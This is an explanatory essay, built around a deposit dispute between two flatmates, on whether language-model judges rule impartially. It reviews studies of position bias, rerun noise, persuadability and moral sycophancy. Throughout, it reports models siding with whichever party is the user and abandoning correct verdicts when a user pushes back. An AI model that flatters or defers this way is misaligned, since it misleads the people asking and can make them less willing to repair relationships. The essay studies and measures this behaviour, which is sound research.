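# Does Showing a Model Both Sides of a Dispute Make Its Judgment Impartial?

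## What impartial judgment between two accounts means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now decide between competing claims in two settings. Developers use them to compare answers written by other models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists ranking model outputs, training reward models (the scoring systems that steer a chatbot's training) and filling public leaderboards among the uses. Ordinary users ask them to judge quarrels. In both settings the model is a judge model, meaning one that has to decide between two parties or two answers. Much of the measurement of judge models comes from comparing answers, so applying it to quarrels takes some inference.

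Suppose two flatmates, A and B, have just moved out, and the landlord has kept £600 of their joint deposit for a burn on the kitchen worktop. Both agree that B caused the burn with a hot pan. B told A about it the same evening, and A, who dealt with the landlord, promised to report it but never did. A repair at that point would have cost £150. A thinks B owes the whole £600, while B thinks A owes most of it. One of them asks a chatbot who is right.

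Suppose A asks the judge model to decide and gives only A's version, which is that B burnt the worktop, the landlord kept the money, and B won't pay. This is one-sided presentation, because the model sees only one party's account before deciding. In joint presentation, the prompt also includes B's account, with the promise and the cheap repair.

The one-sided version can go wrong in two ways that are easily confused. The first is ignorance, since a model that doesn't know about the promise may reasonably find for A on the information it has. The second is sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users to excess. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls the kind that matters most in a quarrel moral sycophancy, which means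 affirming the user's side of a moral conflict whichever side that is.

A model's tone is separate from its verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment moves with the user's signals, from social sycophancy, which includes praise and softened criticism and need not affect the judgment. A chatbot that kindly tells A that A should pay has still ruled against A. The concern here is side-taking, a shift in the verdict toward a party because of who that party is rather than the merits. Models tend to side with whoever is speaking. Adding B's account gives the model information it lacked, but may not reduce this tendency.

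### The duty to hear the other side

The idea that a judge should hear both sides is an old legal principle, known by the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "let the other side be heard". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, treat it as a basic principle of natural justice and give two justifications for it. The modern one is that each party is entitled to a hearing as a matter of fairness. Citing Kelly (1964), *Audi Alteram Partem*, they say the classical principle equally reflected the idea that a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right.

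A hearing can be justified by respect for the people affected even when it cannot improve the decision. According to the Australian judge James Edelman (2015), in *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?*, English judges of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries puzzled over why the omniscient God of Genesis asked Adam whether he had eaten from the tree. God could learn nothing from the reply, so the purpose of the hearing cannot have been to improve the decision. The same issue arose in *Osborn v The Parole Board*, a case about prisoners who wanted oral parole hearings. The Court of Appeal valued a hearing for its usefulness in resolving the issues, but the UK Supreme Court said in 2013 that a fair procedure also pays due respect to the people whose rights are at stake.

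In the flatmates' dispute, pasting B's account into A's prompt helps the model judge accurately, because the £150 repair changes what a sensible judge would say. It does less to make the process fair to B, who may not know that A is consulting a chatbot and whose "account" A may have typed from memory. The main reason to show the model both accounts is therefore to get better answers.

The maxim also requires the listener to be open to persuasion. Suttle and Lillis point out that a decision-maker who has prejudged the question cannot give a fair hearing, though a judge must not be so open that the more skilful advocate wins regardless of the merits. Putting both accounts in the prompt does not ensure that a model will judge this way. It can process all of B's account and still find for A because A is the user.

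### Three tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which a person is impartial, in some respect and toward some group, if which members gain or lose does not influence what that person does. This definition is so thin that a judge model that always ruled for the first account in the prompt would satisfy it, since neither A's identity nor B's would play any part. John Stuart Mill set a stricter standard, requiring a judge to be influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case. The encyclopedia finds this circular, because applying it requires already knowing which considerations those are.

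For a dispute between two parties there is a practical way round the problem. Nobody needs a complete theory of who owes what in order to name a few things that should make no difference. Hold the facts fixed, and the verdict should stay the same when:

1. the other party becomes the user, so that B and not A is asking;
2. the two accounts swap places in the prompt;
3. someone retells one account with the same facts in a different arrangement, for instance opening B's story with the broken promise and not with the pan.

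Judge prompts often include an explicit instruction to be impartial. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces one that instructs the model to "act as an impartial judge" and to keep the order of the responses from influencing its decision. The only way to find out whether the model follows such an instruction is to change the prompt and compare the verdicts.

The user test works only if the facts stay fixed. If A's prompt contains only A's story and B's prompt only B's, changing the user also changes the evidence, and a different verdict might be proper. Researchers who study substantive sycophancy deal with this by using matched prompts, which vary the user's stance but keep the underlying task the same.

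The order test can show that a judge has made an error even when the right answer is unknown. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that reversing two texts cannot change which is better, so a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in at least one of the two presentations. It may be wrong in both if the texts are equally good and the judge has to name a winner.

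Retelling a story without changing its content is harder, because the way people tell it can itself carry information. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, had one model rewrite them, and had four other models judge the originals and the rewrites. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all of them preserved the core conflict. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

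That second figure is only partial evidence for the retelling test. Rewriting a post in the third person removes the "I", so it changes both who seems to be asking and how the story is told, and the two effects can't be separated. The first-person rewrites avoid this problem and still changed 21.3% of verdicts. But they also dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", so some of those changes may come from the new question.

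### Even splits and steady verdicts

An impartial judge may find for one side more often than the other, so counting wins is a poor test of impartiality. Suppose a hundred pairs of flatmates bring disputes of this kind, and in seventy of them the person in A's position has the better case. An impartial and competent judge would find for A's side seventy times, and a judge that found for each side fifty times would get at least twenty cases wrong.

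When a judge sees every dispute in both orders, each party comes first exactly once. If the judge names the same winner both times, the first account gets exactly half of the verdicts, however strong A's side is. An uneven split between first and second accounts is therefore a warning sign, even though an uneven split between A and B may just reflect the merits.

A coin toss passes all three tests but ignores the merits of a dispute. Its odds are the same whoever asks, whichever account comes first and however each story is told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom, having already promised it to one of them. The procedure is impartial but ignores the promise, which is the only claim that counts. Courts take the same view. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van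 Durme, 2025) describes a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his seat on the bench for settling a hard custody case by coin toss.

Passing the three tests is necessary for a good verdict but not sufficient, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew 500 questions from US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented, and wrote each up as a summary of the facts with the best arguments for either side. They then asked three models each question twenty times in identical words. Claude 3.5, a 2024 model and the most consistent of the three, named the same winner all twenty times on 447 questions, and its answers agreed with the court about 53% of the time. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of the questions and agreed with the court about 54% of the time. These cases had divided professional judges, so low agreement with the court is not a serious failing,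 but the more consistent model was no more accurate.

### Flip rate, position bias and rerun noise

Applying the order test to many disputes gives a flip rate, the share of disputes in which swapping the accounts changes the winner. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, compute it by running each pair in both orders and dividing the number of changed winners by the number of pairs. They add that the rate does not distinguish position bias, a judge's consistent lean toward the first or the second account whatever it says, from effects specific to a particular comparison. Zarei and colleagues separate flips by direction. A flip counts as primacy if the account shown first wins in both orders, and as recency if the account shown second wins in both.

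Some flips have nothing to do with order. Judge models can give different answers to the same prompt, and rerun noise is the share of cases in which two runs of an identical prompt give different winners. Its size follows from how firmly the judge holds its view. Say that on the flatmates' dispute the judge picks its usual winner with probability *p*, independently each time. Two runs disagree if the first picks the usual winner and the second does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way about, which has the same probability. Together:

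probability that two identical runs disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model gives its usual verdict with probability *p* = 0.9, two runs on the same prompt will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the time. If order had no influence, swapping the accounts would be the same as rerunning the prompt, and the flip rate would also be 18%. So a reported flip rate of 18% could mean a serious order effect or none at all, and telling which requires knowing how often identical runs disagree.

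Noise can hide a large order effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.9 when A's account comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Swapping the accounts then changes the winner in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, of trials. Rerunning the same order changes the winner 18% of the time in the first arrangement and 48% in the second, an average of 33%. A thirty-point change in A's chances therefore raises the flip rate only nine points above the noise. The direction of the flips shows the effect more clearly. In 36% of trials, whichever account comes first wins both times, and in 6%, whichever comes second does, whereas noise alone would produce equal numbers of each.

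Measured noise varies widely from judge to judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judge models ten times each on the same comparisons, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in word choice) at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself on 0.13% of run pairs on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Zarei and colleagues found that 1.6% to 14.9% of verdicts changed between identical calls.

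Ayyagari and Yagubyan define "flip rate" differently. Ayyagari uses it for how often two reruns disagree, while Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. When there are only two outcomes, Yagubyan's measure is 1 − *p*, so a judge with *p* = 0.9 scores 10% on it and 18% on Ayyagari's. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% also includes any effect of answer order, since the experiment shuffled the answers from run to run.

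Where researchers report both quantities, the comparison can be decisive. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order with four small models and saw no verdict change, whereas swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of them. The retelling figure from van Nuenen and Sachdeva is also well above the noise. Their noise floor was about 4% to 13%, depending on the model, and it was strict because it counted every case in which three identical runs did not all agree. If a model gives one of two possible verdicts with probability *p*, three runs disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 times the figure for two runs.

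An average can still mislead about a single dispute. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts in 4.9% of run pairs overall. In the cases where its verdict ever changed, the figure was about 40%, which corresponds to a *p* of roughly 0.7 if we ignore ties. These inconsistencies are concentrated in close cases, and the flatmates' quarrel, with a burnt worktop on one side and a broken promise on the other, is probably one of them.

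## Judging a dispute from one party's account

A chatbot that is given only flatmate A's side of a dispute may side with A because it lacks B's account, because it defers to A, or both. The verdict alone doesn't show how much each contributes. This matters because adding B's account will supply missing information but may not reduce the deference.

### The same conflict from either side

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents each party's account of a dispute to a model in separate conversations and counts how often the model clears both. The disputes come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on each poster's conduct. The researchers sampled 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and used a language model to keep those with a clear wrongdoer. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the wrongdoer's point of view, producing 1,591 usable pairs. The models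 under test could answer only "YTA" (You're the Asshole) or "NTA" (Not the Asshole). A model's score is the share of pairs in which it answered NTA to both narrators.

On average, the eleven models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 49% to 68%. Size made little difference within the Llama family, where the rate was 68% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 70-billion one. The tests ran between March and September 2025, so none of these models is current.

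Some of the verdicts that clear both parties are consistent, because the two posters ask about different things. In one pair, the original poster asks whether it was wrong not to give a niece money for her graduation, and in the flipped version the niece asks whether she is wrong to feel disappointed. A sensible judge could say no to both. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* compares replies to first-person and third-person versions of the same post. To avoid comparing verdicts on different questions, its prompt has the grader name the act the poster asked about and check whether both replies assign fault for that act.

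The rewriting prompt in *ELEPHANT* can also make a consistent model look sycophantic. It tells GPT-4o to turn "Am I the asshole?" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" A model that answers NTA ("not the asshole") to both questions clears the original poster both times, which is consistent. Most of the flipped posts printed in the paper ask about the narrator's own conduct instead, so the problem would arise only in posts that followed the instruction literally.

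Rewriting also loses facts. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, Wang (2026) audited the flipped posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Among pairs that kept their details, the measured rate was 13 percentage points lower but still substantial. The drop roughly indicates how much missing information contributes, though stories that survive rewriting intact may be simpler disputes. In Wang's tests, DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, cleared both narrators 49% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

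### Why abstention can look like consistency

A model can get a low score without judging consistently. Cheng and colleagues count only pairs with two explicit NTAs, so a model that blames every narrator scores zero, the best possible result, and so does one that never gives a verdict. When they fine-tuned Llama-8B to reduce the problem, two of the resulting models scored zero, but both had failed to give either verdict on most prompts.

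Lech Mazur's opposite-narrator benchmark presents the same dispute from each party's first-person view and counts contradictory verdicts. A model can lower its count by withholding verdicts, because a contradiction requires two of them. Suppose a model decides 40% of the accounts it is given, and whether it decides one account doesn't affect whether it decides the other. It will give two verdicts in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of disputes. If it always sides with the narrator when it answers, it will contradict itself in all of those, or 16% of the total. A second model that always answers and contradicts itself in 20% of disputes would look worse, though it is much more consistent. Dividing contradictions by the number of disputes with two verdicts corrects this, giving rates of 100% for the first model and 20% for the second.

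Declining to judge may still be the best response to a one-sided story. If A has left out the promise, "I'd want to hear B's side first" is better than either verdict. To find out whether a model is being cautious or just avoiding the question, a tester can give it both accounts and see whether it then decides.

### Effects on the person asking

People act on these answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, 1,605 people each imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from forum posts where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model the researchers had set up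 to be either sycophantic or not.

Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
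| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, willingness to repair fell by about 28%, 21% and 10%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither rating differed significantly by whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or by whether participants were told that it came from a person.

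These figures measure the gap between endorsement and criticism. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody had independently established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

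Replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and users didn't seem to notice the slant. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective. A therefore can't rely on noticing when a reply leaves out B's perspective.

### People who hear one side

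People who hear one side of a dispute tend to favor it, even when they have no reason to please anyone. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes. All the students read the background, but some also read both sides' arguments, some read only one side's, and some read neither. They then predicted how many of twenty fully informed jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The experimenters repeatedly told the students who hadn't read both sides' arguments that the jurors had.

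Students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who saw only the defendant's and 11.3 among those who saw both. When 203 other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to about five votes.

This happened because the participants didn't allow enough for the arguments they hadn't heard. They weren't missing facts, since the background contained every fact in the case and the arguments only drew on it. They also weren't deferring to anyone, since they had no connection to either party. A language model might make the same mistake, in which case some of its lean toward A would remain even if it knew all the facts and had no idea who was asking.

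The one-sided groups were also more confident. The range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes was 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for students who had seen both sides, although their predictions were no more accurate overall. The bias was strongest where both sides had persuasive arguments of similar strength. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but it suggests that a quarrel like the flatmates' is a bad one to judge from a single account.

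In a final experiment with 149 students, Brenner and colleagues asked half of them whether the unseen side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question narrowed the gap between those who had seen the plaintiff's case and those who had seen the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker. They seem to have had a reasonable view of the other side's strength but not used it until asked.

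Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice that they lack information when nobody warns them. They recruited 1,261 Americans to read about a school whose water supply was running out and recommend whether to merge it with another school or keep it separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and only the three arguments for one side.

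In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the case for merging and 23% of those who read only the case against. Yet people with half the arguments rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 in the control group.

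Some participants then read the missing arguments. Their overall support for merging ended up close to the control group's, and their confidence fell. But most people in each group kept their original recommendation. Because the two groups started on opposite sides, any remaining leanings could have cancelled out in the overall figure. The result therefore doesn't show that hearing the other side later is as good as hearing both at once.

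### Inference or deference?

It wasn't foolish to recommend a merger after reading three reasons for one and none against. Likewise, a model that hears only A's story has some reason to find for A. How much reason depends on how well people in the wrong can tell their stories. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the user is right, after hearing the story = odds beforehand × P(convincing story if the user is right) / P(convincing story if the user is wrong)

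If people in the wrong can tell an equally convincing story by leaving things out, a convincing story shouldn't change a judge's estimate of who is right. But suppose that one party to each dispute is right and the other wrong, and that 90% of people in the right and 60% of people in the wrong tell a convincing story. Starting from even odds, a convincing story raises the odds that the teller is right to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. A judge who has to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault" should then clear anyone who tells a convincing story. If the two parties' chances of telling one are independent, both do so in 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of disputes, and a judge who hears each account separately clears both.

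I have made up these percentages only as an illustration.

A double-acquittal rate like 48% doesn't prove deference, because a judge that ignores who the user is could produce the same rate.

Such a judge couldn't justify being sure, however. Half the narrators in these pairs are in the wrong, so a well-calibrated judge must assign an average probability of 50% to the narrator being right. A model that averages 80% overestimates how often narrators are right. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, applies a similar standard to a model's first verdict. In one example, a user had changed the locks and warned others about a man because some items were missing and his notebook listed inquiries from three collectors. The user asked Grok 4.6 to say that this was proportionate, and it flatly agreed. The test marked the reply as biased because the reply was more certain than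 the evidence justified.

A model's cautious wording is a poor guide to its uncertainty. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that 33 of 36 replies to first-person prompts about ambiguous social situations used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around one interpretation. Asking the model for a probability makes overconfidence easier to detect.

Overconfidence could still come from the failure that Brenner and colleagues found in students. To isolate deference, Cheng and colleagues rewrote both versions of each conflict in the third person, which kept the story but removed the sign that the user was telling it. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama-8B and from 67% to 68% for Llama-70B. Emotional validation of both sides fell much more, from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama-70B. In these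 models, the first person seems to have affected the tone far more than the verdict, which suggests that the one-sided story was the main cause of the verdicts. A model may still infer that the user is the person whose side the story takes, so the rewriting may not have removed all deference.

*What Did They Mean?* offers weak evidence for the opposite. Models accepted the narrator's reading of events in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

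The evidence is firmer that some recent models defer to a user's opinion when the facts stay the same. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven models judge 240 short moral vignettes, then replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user asserted the opposite verdict. A fairly confident line raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 25.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, but didn't change it for Claude Opus 5. The effect was about 40 points larger on vignettes where a model's own answers were split than on those it always answered the same way. A bare opinion adds very little evidence, so shifts this large are hard to justify as inference. This deference doesn't necessarily favor the narrator, though, because the user's opinion could go against the narrator as easily as for them.

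*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested side-taking more directly, using 60 disputes. It put both accounts in the prompt and changed only which party was labeled "me". The model had the same information whoever was asking, so ignorance of the other side can't explain a change of verdict.

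## What changes when both accounts are in one prompt

Adding B's account to A's prompt tells the model about the promise and the cheap repair. It also lets the model choose between two positions, where before it could only accept or resist one. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested the effect of this choice alone by keeping the arguments the same and changing only how they presented them to the model.

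### The same argument as a rebuttal and as a rival

Kim and Khashabi drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice test sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had eight models answer them with written reasoning. For each model, they then selected questions that another model had answered differently. They chose these so that exactly one of the two answers was correct, and the first model was right about half the time.

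In the conversational version, the model answered first, and the user then replied with the challenger's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the judging version, the model received the question and both answers in a single prompt and was asked which answer was more accurate. On average, the models chose the challenger's answer 56% of the time in conversation and 44% of the time as judges.

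| Model | Adopted the challenger's answer after a user's rebuttal | Chose the challenger's answer side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |

GPT-4o mini was the exception, and the overall gaps for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were small enough to be due to chance. Missing information can't explain the remaining gaps, because the model had both arguments either way. Deference to the user is the obvious explanation, but in the conversation the model had also already taken a position, and the challenge came last.

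Fewer changes of mind don't necessarily mean better answers. Let *c* be the share of its correct answers that a model abandons, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that it gives up for the right one. For a model that starts out right half the time:

final accuracy = ½(1 − *c*) + ½*w* = ½ + ½(*w* − *c*)

In conversation, the models dropped a correct answer an average of 45% of the time (*c*) and fixed a wrong one 66% of the time (*w*), for a final accuracy of about 61%. When they judged both answers side by side, *c* fell to 31% and *w* to 56%, for a final accuracy of about 62%. The fall in *c* raised accuracy and the fall in *w* lowered it, so the net gain was under two percentage points.

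How often the models switched answers depended heavily on how the user worded the challenge. When the user wrote only that the answer should be C, for example, and gave no reasons, the models switched 84.5% of the time and abandoned 76% of their correct answers. When a formally worded message gave just the answer, they switched only 24% of the time. Kim and Khashabi advise anyone who wants to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as a comparison. That is sensible for questions with an answer key, but in a quarrel both positions belong to people, one of whom is usually writing the prompt.

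### Two advocates before a model judge

Suttle and Lillis come closer to a real dispute. They took fifteen appeal decisions in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. In each trial, the judge model received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, in random order and from two different advocates. The judges were 20 configurations, many of them the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning before answering, and together they decided about 24,000 trials.

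Since professional judges had disagreed about these cases, there was no answer key. Suttle and Lillis instead measured how much the verdict depended on who was arguing. Each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, so a judge that decided purely on the facts and the law would give each advocate about half the wins. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them:

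persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A judge scores 0.25 on a pairing if one advocate wins 75% of the time, and 0.5, the maximum, if one advocate always wins. The judge's overall score pools all six pairings of advocates.

Overall scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pairing won between 58% and 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. The low end of the overall range should be discounted somewhat, because the formula drops the sign of each difference and chance therefore inflates the score. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge unaffected by the advocates would still score around 0.04.

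The advocates' relative strength still affected even the better judges considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger of two thinking budgets (the amount of reasoning it may write before answering) had an overall score of 0.10, but in its most lopsided pairing it ruled for the stronger advocate 73% of the time. Whether that rate is too high depends on why the stronger advocate won.

### Hearing one argument or two

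Suttle and Lillis used the same cases and arguments to make a direct comparison with one-sided persuasion. Each judge first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt that didn't mention the earlier verdict or in a conversation that showed the judge its own verdict and reasoning, followed by a user message making the argument.

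| Judge model | Switched after a fresh one-sided prompt | Switched after a user challenged its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller thinking budget | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | 44% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
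| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

The Claude models were 31 to 59 percentage points more likely to switch when a user challenged a verdict they had already given. The opposing argument was the same in both prompts, and the conversation also included the model's own reasons for its first verdict, which should have made it less likely to switch. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek did become less likely to switch. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, and it is hard to see what else would explain a gap that large.

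They add that hearing two advocates largely removes the problem, because the model no longer has a single user position to agree with. That is plausible, but their two-sided prompt also took the user out of the dispute. It introduced the arguments with "One side argues as follows" and "The other side argues as follows", and did not suggest that either party was asking. When A pastes in B's account and asks "who's right, me or my flatmate?", the model still has a user position to agree with.

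### Why a weak judge can look steady

A low persuadability score can reflect either good judgment or a lack of judgment. A judge with a firm view of every case rules for the same side no matter who argues it. Because advocates are assigned to sides at random, each wins half the time, and the judge scores zero, apart from chance variation. A judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one effectively picks at random, so it also scores about zero.

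Between two advocates, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest overall score of all twenty configurations. But a single opposing argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. It showed a statistically significant preference for one party in only eight of the fifteen cases, compared with thirteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two small Mistral models also scored low between two advocates and switched in at least 75% of one-sided trials. Any argument seems to sway these models, so two opposed arguments roughly cancel out.

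Gemini 3 Pro's low score with two advocates more likely reflects a view of the case, since its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched in only 7% to 11% of one-sided trials. A model must have some ability to tell which of two arguments is better to be swayed by the better one, which may be why Qwen3-32B was measured as more persuadable than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

A judge that can't compare accounts may also reward exaggeration. *Adversarial Decision Making*, an economic model of a court that must choose between two parties' interpretations of the evidence, finds that the court's errors favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which interpretation is likelier. Suppose B's fair share of the deposit is £150, and A claims £600 while B offers £100. A judge that must choose one of those two figures and does so at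 random makes B pay £350 on average, which is £200 too much, because A's claim is further from the fair share than B's offer.

### Better reasons or better rhetoric

GPT-5.1 may beat GPT-4o by raising a point that GPT-4o missed, which gives the judge new information, as hearing both sides should. It may also win by writing more fluently, which is not a good reason for the verdict to change. Suttle and Lillis tried to tell these two cases apart in several ways.

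In their most direct test, each of two advocates argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. Its win rate averaged about 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1, which fits the idea that hints about content help a weaker advocate more. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself (GPT-4o arguing before DeepSeek, at 68%). The eight-out-of-eight pattern is also weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because all four judges assessed arguments from the same two advocates.

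A second, more indirect test of whether legal content drives persuasion compared jurisdictions. Models probably know more US law than Irish law, so if legal content drives persuasion, a model judge should respond more to good arguments in US cases, where it is more likely to recognise them. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But it varied significantly across the three jurisdictions in only 13, and with five cases from each jurisdiction, a few unusual disputes could produce the pattern.

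Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, though the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance, so their choices are an unreliable standard for checking the model judges. Still, the model judges may have been responding to something that trained readers don't value.

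The number of arguments each advocate makes may influence a model's judgment. All four Qwen configurations favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, one of them 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro leaned toward the advocate who made fewer. Submissions built mainly on the wording of the law also did better than those built mainly on its purpose, though this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

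So the content of an account does seem to affect the verdict, but these tests don't show how much. In the flatmates' quarrel, B's account could change the verdict because it mentions the promise, or because B writes well.

### Swapping the parties

Suttle and Lillis also reran every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Depending on the judge, this changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, so Suttle and Lillis go too far when they conclude that the order decides who wins in those trials.

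To gauge noise, they had the judges decide the cases with no arguments, and most gave their usual verdict for a case around 90% of the time. But a flip rate should be compared with rerun noise, the chance that two runs on the same case give different verdicts. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability *p*, that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is higher than the roughly 10% chance that a single verdict is unusual. Because judges are firmer on some cases than on others, applying the formula to the average *p* gives the highest flip rate that noise could explain.

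| Judge model | *p*, without arguments | Most that noise would change | Changed by reversing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 0.97 | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.94 | 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.88 | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 40% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.93 | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 0.92 | 15% | 11% |
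| Magistral Small | 0.71 | 41% | 38% |

By this stricter standard, the effect is clear for the first four judges. For GPT-5.1, the excess is too small to distinguish from chance, since each judge appears to have had only about 116 pairs of trials, based on the published percentages. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows no excess. Most of the other thirteen configurations resemble GPT-5.1, with flips slightly above or below the noise level.

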